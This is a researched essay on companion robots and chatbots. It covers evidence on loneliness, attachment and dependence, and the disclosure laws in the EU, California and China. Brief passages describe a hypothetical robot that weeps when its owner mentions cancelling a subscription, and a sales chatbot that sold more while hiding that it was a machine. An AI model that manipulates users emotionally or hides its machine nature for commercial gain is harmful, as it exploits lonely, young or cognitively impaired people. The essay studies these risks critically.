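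Results also depend on the person. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technology for people with dementia, describes an analysis in which people with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more from Paro. The researchers recommended it only for people with low to moderate agitation. In another study, residents with severe dementia who attended nurse-led group sessions with Paro had a stable quality of life and took less psychotropic medication.

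Those sessions involved trained staff, so it is hard to say how much of the benefit came from the seal and how much from the nurses. Two later trials address this problem in opposite ways. Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, gave 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium two one-hour sessions with Paro, while 42 others spent the time with a research assistant. This is a much more demanding test than comparing the robot with nothing, and it matters most to a hospital considering robots in place of visitors.

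*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, from 2026, had residents use Paro on their own instead of with staff. The researchers randomly assigned six group homes to offer the robot once or three times a week for a month. Among the 85 participants, the severity of symptoms such as agitation differed by 1.98 points in favor of three sessions, but the plausible range ran from an improvement of 4.10 points to a worsening of 0.15. The researchers attributed the lack of a significant result to the small sample, which may be right, but the trial can't rule out that the extra sessions made no difference. Caregiver burden did fall significantly in the homes with three sessions, by 3.29 points on a scale that goes up to 60. Caregivers normally supply both scores, and they would have known how often the robot came. Every home had Paro, so the trial can't show whether having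 the robot is better than not having it.

None of these trials lasted longer than a few months, and the one in a hospital consisted of only two sessions. They measured mood, agitation, pain or burden, which reveal little about whether residents miss Paro when it is gone. An older trial with forty residents of a New Zealand care home came closer to studying human ties. Over twelve weeks, residents who had sessions with Paro became less lonely than those who did the home's other activities. Residents also touched and talked to Paro more than the home's dog, and talked about it more with each other. *Comparison of Verbal and Emotional Responses of Elderly People with Mild/Moderate Dementia* mentions this comparison with a living dog and warns that observers' expectations can bias such research.

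### ElliQ and the end of Moxie

ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop companion for older people who live alone. Its rounded head sits next to a tablet and has no face, but it lights up and turns toward whoever is speaking. Unlike most voice assistants, ElliQ starts conversations, for example by asking how its owner slept or suggesting a phone call to a relative.

New York State's Office for the Aging began giving ElliQ to more than 800 older residents in 2022. A year later, the office announced a "95% reduction in loneliness" and said users interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week. An average fall of 95 percent would mean almost nobody was lonely, so the figure more likely refers to the share of users who said the robot helped. The program had no comparison group without a robot. People who agree to have a talking robot may be the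 ones most likely to enjoy it, and those who returned it or stopped using it may have been harder to survey.

Thirty interactions a day could also come from either a contented user or a dependent one. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know what the robot had replaced and how users coped without it. A woman who spends her mornings talking to ElliQ has lost little if she used to spend them with the television on, but more if she used to spend them at a neighbor's house.

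Moxie was a small blue-green robot with an animated face on a curved screen. The California company Embodied sold it for about $800 as a companion to help children aged five to ten practice social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had fallen through. It said that the robots, whose conversations depended on its servers, would soon stop working and that it could not offer refunds. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children.

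Parents posted videos of children crying as they said goodbye to Moxie. The children had probably known all along that it was a robot, and their distress is the clearest everyday evidence that knowing this does not prevent attachment. But the videos can't show how common the distress was or how long it lasted, since parents were unlikely to post videos of children who weren't upset. Grief alone also doesn't prove harm. Parents let children keep short-lived pets even though the children will probably grieve when they die. The cause of the loss was new, because a working robot stopped talking over a funding problem. Embodied later released software that let technically able owners run their Moxies from a home computer, so some of the robots kept working.

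### What studies of chatbots add

Robots that converse freely are still too new for much long-term research, so the best evidence on machines that talk comes from chatbots. Fang, Liu and their colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran the largest randomized study of this kind, with 981 adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. Each participant was assigned one of nine combinations of format (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or a free choice).

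In simplified form, their main model for an outcome such as loneliness was

$$Y_{\text{end}}=\alpha+\beta_0Y_{\text{start}}+\beta_M M+\beta_T T+\beta_D D+\text{age and gender},$$

where $M$ is the mode (text or one of the voices), $T$ is the type of conversation and $D$ is the average time per day. Chance determined $M$ and $T$, so differences between those groups can show cause and effect. The participants themselves determined $D$, apart from the five-minute minimum.

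In the best-known result, people who used the chatbot for longer ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, depended on it more and had more problematic use. The link with dependence was the strongest ($\beta_D = 0.10$, compared with 0.03 for loneliness). These links do not show that chatbots make people lonely. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, and the model would show the same link even if the chatbot had eased the pain. Controlling for loneliness at the start does not solve this, because the partner had not yet left.

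On average, participants' loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The voice results are the most relevant to the question about EMO because they show what happens when a chatbot becomes more expressive. Among people who spent the same time with the chatbot, those who used the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. But the engaging voice also kept people talking for 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 minutes for text. The comparison holds time constant, so it leaves out any effect the voice had by making people stay longer, and it does not establish that expressiveness protects people. The advantages also faded with heavy use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice had the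 worst results, with more problematic use and less time with other people than text.

Most participants were light users. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the study required, and nearly three quarters had never tried a companion chatbot. The study therefore can't establish how these chatbots affect people who seek them out and use them heavily.

Two other studies looked at companion chatbots directly and included a comparison group. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people talked to a chatbot every day for a week and felt less lonely after each session than before it. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, probably because people answered the same questions every day, but chatbot users were less lonely than the controls on most days. The analysis covered only people who completed all seven days, so it excluded anyone who disliked the chatbot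 enough to quit.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to three weeks of either word games or ten minutes a day with Replika, a popular companion chatbot. The researchers found no significant overall effect on participants' social lives. People with a stronger wish for company tended to anthropomorphize the chatbot more, and those who did so reported more influence on their relationships with family and friends. These links are correlations, and the influence could be good or bad. Still, they suggest that the chatbot may affect some people a good deal even though the average effect is near zero.

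The chatbot studies provide stronger evidence of short-term relief from loneliness than of any lasting change in someone's social life. They also used models that are now old. Today's chatbots may be better company, which could increase both the relief and people's attachment to them.

### What a body and a face add

People can become attached to a machine through words alone, as many Replika users have, so the question for EMO is how much a physical face adds. A 2015 survey of 33 experiments found that people usually responded more positively to a robot in the room than to the same robot on a screen, and were more easily persuaded by it. When both appeared on a screen, a robot had no clear advantage over an animated character. Physical presence therefore seemed to matter more than having a robot's body. Nearly all of these experiments were single short sessions.

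In a 2008 study, 45 people who wanted to lose weight kept a diary at home for weeks, using a small robot coach, the same program on a computer, or paper. Those with the robot kept going for nearly twice as long and felt closer to it, although they did not lose significantly more weight during the study. The robot had simple moving eyes and a touch screen. If a plain face can nearly double the time people spend with a program, makers of companions have a strong commercial reason to add one. Adding a face would also increase the exposure that Fang and colleagues linked with dependence.

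The small comparison by Kim, Lee and Mutlu, described earlier, also favored a robot over text or voice alone for building a connection. No published study seems to have compared living with a realistic silicone face for months to living with a plainer face or a screen. So it is only a guess that EMO's lips would deepen attachment more than a cartoon face and good conversation can. Realism could even slow attachment at first if the face makes people uneasy.

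### Lifelike companions on the market

Manufacturers are releasing humanlike robots without waiting for this research. The clearest example is the U1, a life-sized humanoid with silicone skin that the Chinese company UBTech launched in Shenzhen on 30 June 2026. *UBTech launches lifelike humanoid robots built for companionship in China* (Chang, 2026) describes a male and a female version that hold conversations and make eye contact. *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion’* (Global Times, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot recognizes more than 20 emotional states with over 90 percent accuracy. Only adults may buy or use it.

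| Robot | Maker | Status | Price in yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite, Pro and Ultra | UBTech | On sale; first deliveries in September 2026, according to UBTech | 119,800 to 990,000 |
| Moya | DroidUp | Shown in January 2026; market entry expected in late 2026 | About 1.2 million |
| Yansyn-X2 | Yanxi Technology | Stage demonstration in September 2026 | – |
| Lifelike heads | AheadForm | Shown on video in October 2025, not yet on sale then | – |

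The sales pitch for the U1 is about attachment. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a promise that the robot "will love you unconditionally". Mehrotra's *China's UBTech unveils eerily lifelike companion robots* (2026) reports that UBTech also envisions custom versions with a particular person's face and voice. If someone ordered a copy of a dead husband, the seller would know that the attachment existed before the robot arrived.

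The number of people who live with a U1 is harder to establish. UBTech's founder, Zhou Jian, said at the launch that preorders had passed 10,000. 证券时报's *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付* later reported more than 13,000 orders, with deliveries to begin on 16 September. On 28 September, customer service at UBTech's online store told National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) that the robot was still on presale and none had shipped. UBTech replied the same day that deliveries had begun, in order of booking.

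The first large order UBTech has announced for its lifelike humanoids came from a car dealer. 金融界's *优必选与永达汽车签约 400台U1 Pro订单金额超6500万元* (2026) reports that Yongda will take 400 of the U1 Pro for demonstrations, sales promotion and customer service, so these robots will mostly meet car shoppers. The order amounts to 20 to 27 percent of what UBTech can deliver this year, according to a summary of analysts' notes by the financial site 中财网. That implies UBTech can deliver at most about 1,500 to 2,000 robots this year, far fewer than the reported orders and well short of the company's goal of a production capacity of 50,000.

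The same summary describes the U1 Pro as a stationary companion that cannot walk by itself or do housework. Zhou had defended a price of 100,000 to 200,000 yuan for a robot that does chores, offers emotional companionship and looks attractive. The Pro costs 169,800 yuan and offers only the companionship and the looks.

The U1's emotional model runs on a processor inside the robot, and according to Chang, it stores user data there instead of uploading it. If that holds in practice, the robot should leak less of what its owner tells it and, unlike Moxie, might keep talking if its maker, UBTech, failed.

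eWeek's *China Unveils World’s First ‘Biomimetic AI Robot’ Capable of Human-Like Walking* (2026) describes DroidUp's Moya, a humanoid 1.65 meters tall that smiles, makes eye contact and keeps its body at 32 to 36 degrees Celsius. The company says the warmth makes interactions feel more natural. It plans to place Moya in health care, education and business rather than in homes. AheadForm likewise recommended its heads for workplaces, although its founder, Yuhang Hu, has since spoken of robots as companions.

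*Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* (Vătu, 2026) introduced English-speaking readers to the Yansyn-X2, the robot that cries. According to PCWPlus' *Túlléptünk egy újabb határt*, an AI model analyzes the tone and content of a conversation, motors set the silicone face to match, and tiny channels deliver a drop of liquid to the corner of the eye. At a conference in Shanghai, someone asked the robot whether it could cry, and a few seconds later it looked sad and shed a single tear. The robot can turn its head and gesture but can't walk.

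The tear on stage fooled nobody because everybody knew it came on request. The same robot could cry at home when its owner mentions canceling a subscription. There is no report that anyone plans this, but the model that processes the conversation would make it easy to do, and a tear would probably be harder to ignore than a message on a screen.

### Whether companions replace people

Hu and colleagues warn that robots could create ties that harm ordinary relationships, and Lipson fears that some people will choose machines over other people. A Weibo user quoted by Global Times said buyers would pay a fortune for a companion that is "endlessly gentle and compliant", yet want to leave a real relationship at the first sign of friction. If so, the harm would come from people getting used to compliance, even if they spent as much time with friends as before.

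Other people have little company to lose and welcome such machines. Another user in the same article said she would gladly buy a robot that reminded her to take her medicine and called for help when she fell ill. Others argue that shy people can practice socializing with a patient machine. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, many more said it had encouraged contact with other people than said it had replaced it. The students were judging their own experience and had chosen to keep using the app, so the results probably make it look better than it is.

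Both sides may be right about different people. Suppose someone spends $r$ hours a week with a robot, a share $d$ of which used to go to human company, and gains $g$ hours of human company because of the robot, perhaps because it suggests calling a friend. The weekly change in time with people is then

$$\Delta H = g - d\,r.$$

A retired man who sees people for three hours a week might spend 14 hours a week with a robot, nearly all of it in place of television. If $d$ is 5 percent and the robot prompts an extra hour of phone calls, he gains a net 0.3 hours of human contact. A student with a busy social life might spend the same 14 hours with the robot but take half of them from time with friends. If the robot prompts no extra contact, the student loses seven hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why an average across both kinds of user could mislead. Some hours of contact also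 matter more than others, and the retired man might lose more than the total suggests if his daughter stops visiting because she thinks the robot keeps him company.

A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning people to a lifelike robot, a plainer one, a chatbot or no machine, and following them for at least a year. Researchers would record visits and calls as they happen, question friends and relatives as well as the users, and report results separately for people who were isolated at the start. Taking the robot away at the end would show who had become dependent, though participants would have to be warned beforehand. Lipson's fear would gain support if people with the lifelike robot saw others less than those without one. If isolated people saw others more and coped well once the robot was gone, the results would support the optimists. The CNRS Ethics Committee's *OPINION 2024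 46* (2024), from France's national research organization, calls for similar research, with large, long studies in realistic conditions of how people relate to "their" robots and how widespread use affects human relationships.

**Children** learn how friendship works partly from playmates who get bored, cheat or want their toy back. A robot that never does any of this could leave a child less prepared for other children. There is also some evidence that robots can help. In a 2018 study, twelve children with autism played games at home with a social robot for a month, and afterwards they were better at sharing attention with adults even when the robot wasn't there. However, an adult took part in the daily sessions, and there was no comparison group. Moxie's closure showed that children can grieve for a robot, but no comparable study shows whether such a companion helps or hinders friendships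 over several years. Lipson expects today's high school students to spend most of their lives alongside human-shaped machines, so the question will matter in adulthood too.

**Older people** with sound minds can judge for themselves whether a robot is good company, and overriding their choice to protect them would be condescending. The greater risk may be that families visit less or care homes cut staff because of the robot, as Sparrow and Sparrow feared, and the older person has no say in either decision. A study like New York's ElliQ program should therefore count visitors as well as conversations with the robot.

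**People with cognitive decline** often can't report reliably whether they miss a robot or want it at all. One resident may forget the robot seal Paro between sessions and enjoy each one without becoming dependent, while another may look for it all afternoon without being able to explain what is wrong. Staff have to watch for such distress, which is a reason for caution about robots that need no staff. In the 2026 group-home trial, more frequent sessions made caregivers feel less burdened. The burden score doesn't show whether that would give them more time to sit with residents or persuade a manager that the home needs fewer caregivers.

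## Keeping people aware that they face a machine

Engineers and lawmakers have mostly responded to worries about humanlike robots with disclosure, which means telling people, by words, label or appearance, that they are dealing with a machine. EMO's bluish skin is disclosure by appearance, which costs almost nothing and works before the robot speaks.

### Marks on the robot

Science News Explores describes EMO's skin as slightly blue. The tint might look gray or disappear under a warm lamp or on a video call whose software corrects colors, and blind people can't see it. People who do notice it have to guess what it means, because no convention links blue skin with robots the way an orange tip marks a toy gun for Americans.

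The tint may also make the face less pleasant. Bluish lips can be a sign of too little oxygen, and Mori put corpses in his uncanny valley. If mismatched features cause unease, lifelike movement in a blue mouth adds another mismatch. Nobody seems to have compared EMO's blue face with a pink one.

Alexander Diel's alternative, a simple face on a screen, avoids the mismatch, but a smiley can't help a listener in a noisy canteen tell one consonant from another. This hardly matters for a robot that announces dinner. A drawn face with accurate mouth shapes might be a fair compromise for a robot that talks with people who are hard of hearing, since nobody would mistake the drawing for skin.

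Visible machinery is harder to misread than a tint. It may also lead people to attribute less feeling to the robot, as Gray and Wegner's participants did when they saw a robot's wiring instead of its face. But a talking robot normally turns its face to its listener, which would hide an open panel at the back for most of a conversation. Hospital staff also have to clean whatever patients touch, and a closed skin is easier to wipe than cables and hinges.

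A distinctive voice can identify a machine in the dark or over the telephone. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan proposed running artificial voices through a ring modulator, a simple audio effect that makes speech sound metallic. Unlike an announcement at the start of a conversation, the effect would still be heard by someone who joined halfway through. It could disadvantage people with hearing loss if it made words harder to follow.

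Spoken reminders are the most explicit way to mark a robot as a machine, but also the most tiresome. At the rate of use reported for ElliQ in New York, a robot that gave a reminder each time it was used would do so more than 9,000 times a year, and its user would presumably soon stop listening. Someone with severe memory loss might instead hear each reminder as new information, and perhaps be disappointed by it.

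### Where the principle comes from

In 2010, two British research councils invited experts to draw up rules for robots, which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) published as five principles of robotics. Under the fourth, robots are manufactured artefacts that must not have deceptive designs that exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The group accepted that a robot toy might give comfort by seeming to have feelings, as long as people could "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is.

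In *Turing's Red Flag* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh proposed a law with two requirements. Designers would have to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and the system would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. He named the proposal after a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of each self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. A robot that perfectly copied a human being but began by saying "I am a robot" would meet the second requirement but not the first. EMO's tint is an attempt to keep the robot from being mistaken for a human, as the first requires.

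The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), which compares artificial people with forged banknotes. Forgery harms even people who never touch a forged note, because it weakens trust in all money. Dennett thought counterfeit people would weaken trust between human beings in the same way, and he wanted heavy penalties for making them or passing them on. He was writing about digital people, which a company can copy by the million. The comparison is weaker for robots, which have to be built and delivered individually. But humanlike robots could still harm people who have never met one, if others wrongly suspect them of being machines, and a survey of robot users would miss that harm.

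Engineers also have voluntary standards. BS 8611, a British guide first published in 2016, treats deception and unnecessary anthropomorphism as ethical hazards, which a manufacturer should assess much as it would the risk of physical injury. IEEE 7001, an international standard from 2021, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. A hospital could require a particular level in its purchase contract. But IEEE 7001 mainly covers whether people can find out what a system did and why, so a robot might meet a high level and still look entirely human.

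### Objections to disclosure

Telling people that they face a machine may take away a benefit without helping them. Suppose a woman with severe dementia is calm only when she holds a robotic seal that she takes for a live animal. If somebody corrects her, she loses that comfort, and she can't use the information to protect herself. The EPSRC's version of the principle can allow for her case, because her daughter can check on her behalf who made the seal and what it records, and decide whether it should stay. A rule that the robot must keep correcting the woman herself is much harder to defend.

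Another objection is that adults may choose an illusion. A man who owns a U1 Pro knows what he bought and may want to forget it for the evening, and a reminder every few hours would keep breaking the illusion. This is a good argument against repeated reminders for adults who understand what they have. It doesn't count against the first notice, because people can't choose an illusion without knowing that it is one. The owner's choice also doesn't cover a visitor who shakes the robot's hand at the door.

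Labels also affect how people see whoever doesn't carry one. Suppose that one conversation partner in a hundred is a robot that looks human, and that a share $c$ of these robots carry a label. If all real people look human and none carries a label, then

$$P(\text{robot} \mid \text{no label}) = \frac{0.01\,(1-c)}{0.01\,(1-c) + 0.99}.$$

Without labels, the chance that an apparent person is a robot is 1 in 100. If 90 percent of robots carry a label, the chance that someone without one is a robot falls to about 1 in 1,000, and people can reasonably relax. But the unlabeled robots would include those whose owners most want them to pass as human, and people who had learned to take a missing label as reassurance would be easier to swindle. This is a reason to enforce a labeling law well, but it hardly shows that people would be better off without one.

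### The European rule

The European Union has made a version of Walsh's second demand binding. Article 50(1) of its AI Act, whose current text appears in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is anyone who puts an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. The duty does not apply if, given the circumstances, it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI.

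The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Digital Omnibus, a revision of the Act adopted earlier in the year, delayed only the separate duty to put machine-readable marks in generated content. Companies had until 2 December to meet that duty for systems already on the market. National authorities do most of the enforcing and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

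The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably start from them. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that an interaction is artificial, while a close likeness to a person or animal makes it less obvious. A maker can't rely on the exception if the likely audience includes children, older people or people with disabilities to whom it is less obvious that they face a machine.

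**A cartoonish robot** such as Pepper is easy to recognize as a robot, but the Act's exception applies only when it is obvious that people are dealing with an AI system. A person might be speaking through the robot, as a hidden operator did in several of the experiments on trust. The maker could probably rely on the exception among trained staff who know how the robot works. In a shop where children wander in, it would be safer to have the robot say that it is an AI system.

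EMO, as used at Columbia, is outside the rule. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service only for scientific research, and the robot in the lip study recited texts without holding a two-way exchange. In a similar example from the Commission, researchers testing whether people can tell a spoken AI from a human don't have to disclose the AI beforehand.

Suppose a company sold EMO in Europe as a conversation partner. An adult at a trade fair would have little doubt that a bald, bluish head on a base was a machine. But its builders hope to see such robots in schools and in elder care, and the exception probably would not apply with those audiences. The blue skin would then not be enough, and EMO would have to tell people that it is a machine in a way they could understand.

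**An android that passes for human** does not qualify for the exception. It must tell each new person that it is a machine no later than their first interaction, so a U1 in a European home would have to tell the owner's guests as well as the owner. A line in the manual doesn't meet this requirement, and a distinctive tone isn't enough on its own. The maker must also ensure that the robot says it is a machine whenever somebody asks. Asking the robot should therefore answer Live Science's question about the person one is talking to, at least in Europe and when the maker obeys the law.

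The rule still has gaps. An android that sits in a lobby, breathing and blinking, doesn't interact with anyone, so the rule would not have covered the two-second glimpse of Repliee. Visitors who talk to a remote-controlled double like Ishiguro's Geminoid are talking with a human, so a duty to announce an AI would not seem to apply.

The Commission considers one prominent notice enough in most cases. It expects periodic reminders where people may become attached or dependent, as with AI companions, or may be misled on matters such as health or money. It also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices seen too often, and asks for reminders that fit the situation. Makers are largely left to decide how to satisfy both concerns. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons on the draft guidelines, found the test of obviousness too abstract to help small companies without legal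 departments. The final guidelines still use that test.

Article 50(1) also puts the duty on the maker, although a false belief can come from what other people say about the robot, as in some of the dementia studies. The Commission's example of a system that isn't obviously artificial is a robotic pet that closely resembles a real one. Even if the maker labeled the pet clearly, a nurse could tell a patient that it was real without breaking this rule.

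Another paragraph of the article covers machines that read emotions. If the U1 reads emotions, as UBTech claims, and so counts as an emotion recognition system under the Act, a care home using it would have to tell residents that it was reading theirs. A private owner would not have to tell guests, because the Act exempts purely personal use from this duty. The Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, so a teaching robot that inferred pupils' moods could be illegal even if it were clearly labeled.

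### California and China

California had a disclosure law years before the EU, but it was written for social media. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), the law defines a bot as an automated online account, which would exclude a robot posing as a human salesman in a showroom. AB 410, a bill to amend the law, stalled in committee in August 2025.

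The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that talk like people, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. This protects fewer people than the European rule, since someone who has bought a robot companion is unlikely to be misled about it. Regardless of whether a user would be misled, the operator must tell users it knows to be minors that they are dealing with AI, and remind them at least every three hours.

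The law doesn't mention robots. It excludes voice-controlled speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions, which suggests that a device that does these things can be covered. A talking companion such as ElliQ or the U1 probably would be. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), the text of another law, supports this reading because it refers to toys that "include" a companion chatbot. California will ban the manufacture and sale of such toys for children under 16 from January 2027 until the end of 2030. A new Moxie could not be sold there as a toy during that time, even with a label.

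GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains a law signed on 10 September that deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors. It instead requires periodic notices in language suited to a child, and reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion. The new duties start on 1 July 2027, but the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for Californian laws, so the text appears to leave a six-month gap between the end of the three-hour reminder and the start of its replacement.

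Jiang (2026) reports in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* that China's Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued interim measures on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. The measures cover public services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication and offer sustained emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches one million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026) describes strict limits on content for minors, including anything that could provoke extreme emotional responses.

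An earlier draft, published in December 2025, would have required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with AI, to remind them again if they seemed to be growing dependent, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the draft applied to interaction through text, images, audio, video "or other means", which is broad enough to include a robot's silicone face. The scope of the final measures also depends on the kind of interaction, so they seem to apply to the U1, which UBTech launched two weeks before they took effect. The company might argue that a robot with its emotional model on board is a product and not a service, but it would be odd to exclude a robot that talks to its owner every day.

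| Rule | In force | What it requires | Does it reach a talking robot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | 2 August 2026 | Notice that it is AI, unless obvious | Yes |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Disclosure by bots that would otherwise deceive people online about sales or votes | No, unless it acts through an online account |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice if users would be misled; reminders for known minors | Probably, if it sustains a relationship |
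| California's SB 867 | 1 January 2027 | No toys with companion chatbots until 2031 | Yes, if it is a toy for under-16s |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Safety assessments and limits on content for minors, among other duties | Probably, if it offers sustained emotional interaction |

### What happens when people are told

Disclosure can greatly change how people respond to a machine. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls made by either a person or a voice chatbot to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When the chatbot did not reveal that it was a machine, it sold as well as experienced staff and about four times as well as beginners. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less caring, although it was the same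 system.

It is unclear whether the warned customers were better off, since some may have turned down an offer that suited them. But the result shows how much a seller can gain by not telling customers they are talking to a machine, which is a strong reason not to let sellers decide whether to disclose this. The effect may be smaller today, now that talking to machines is routine.

Disclosure can also leave both sides worse off. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which two players do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating. A program that participants took for a human was better than real people at getting them to cooperate. It lost this advantage when they knew it was a program. Their reluctance lasted through the session, even though the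 program kept behaving cooperatively. This is only weak evidence of how people would respond after six months with the same machine.

Evidence is mixed on whether disclosure makes emotional support less helpful. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that AI-written replies to people's troubles made them feel more heard than human replies did, but that people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. This is the best support for the objection that disclosure destroys a benefit. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had 98 people talk about themselves to what they believed was either a chatbot or a person, though a person wrote the answers in both cases. People who opened up about their feelings benefited about as much with the supposed chatbot as with the supposed person, so believing that one is talking to a machine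 need not take away the comfort.

These four experiments used text or a voice. *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), by Van Straten, Peter and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment with a robot, in which 144 children aged eight and nine met Nao. The children who learned that the robot had no feelings, self-awareness or understanding of other people saw it as less alive and less humanlike than the other children did, and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it.

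That was a single meeting with a plastic robot, and the closeness a child feels in one session may differ from attachment that grows over a year. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment over several months with a face like EMO's, with one group hearing the explanation once, another regularly and a third not at all.

### Which worries a label can meet

A label saying that a robot is a machine works best when the concern is that people will mistake the robot for a human, because it gives them the fact they lack. People must notice and understand the label, and the robot's owner must be willing to use one, whether out of honesty or fear of a fine.

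It does less to stop people attributing feelings to a robot, as the story of Anita and the couch suggests. The children who met Nao changed their view after a fuller explanation of its mind. A useful notice for a social robot would therefore explain what its expressions do and don't mean. Preferably a person would deliver it, since a robot that says it has no feelings while making a tender face sends conflicting messages.

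Overtrust is a separate problem. The Commission says one purpose of Article 50(1) is to prevent overreliance, and the drop in trust among the children and the telephone customers shows that a notice can have such an effect. But a notice that makes people doubt every robot equally would also put them off the reliable ones. The people who followed the robot in the mock fire already had a label to read, but they needed to know how often it went the wrong way. People using a care robot would similarly need to know how often it makes mistakes with medicines and who pays for its recommendations.

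Attachment is probably the hardest concern to address by telling people they face a machine, since the children who cried over Moxie already knew it was one. California's new law for children instead restricts what the machine may do. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep it from falsely claiming emotions, simulating romantic interest, discouraging a child from taking breaks, or requesting purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". If the law covers robots, one that wept when a child's subscription was about to run out could break that last rule, even if it had clearly said it was a machine. The law would not protect an adult from the same behavior unless the operator had failed to check ages and therefore had to treat every user as a child.
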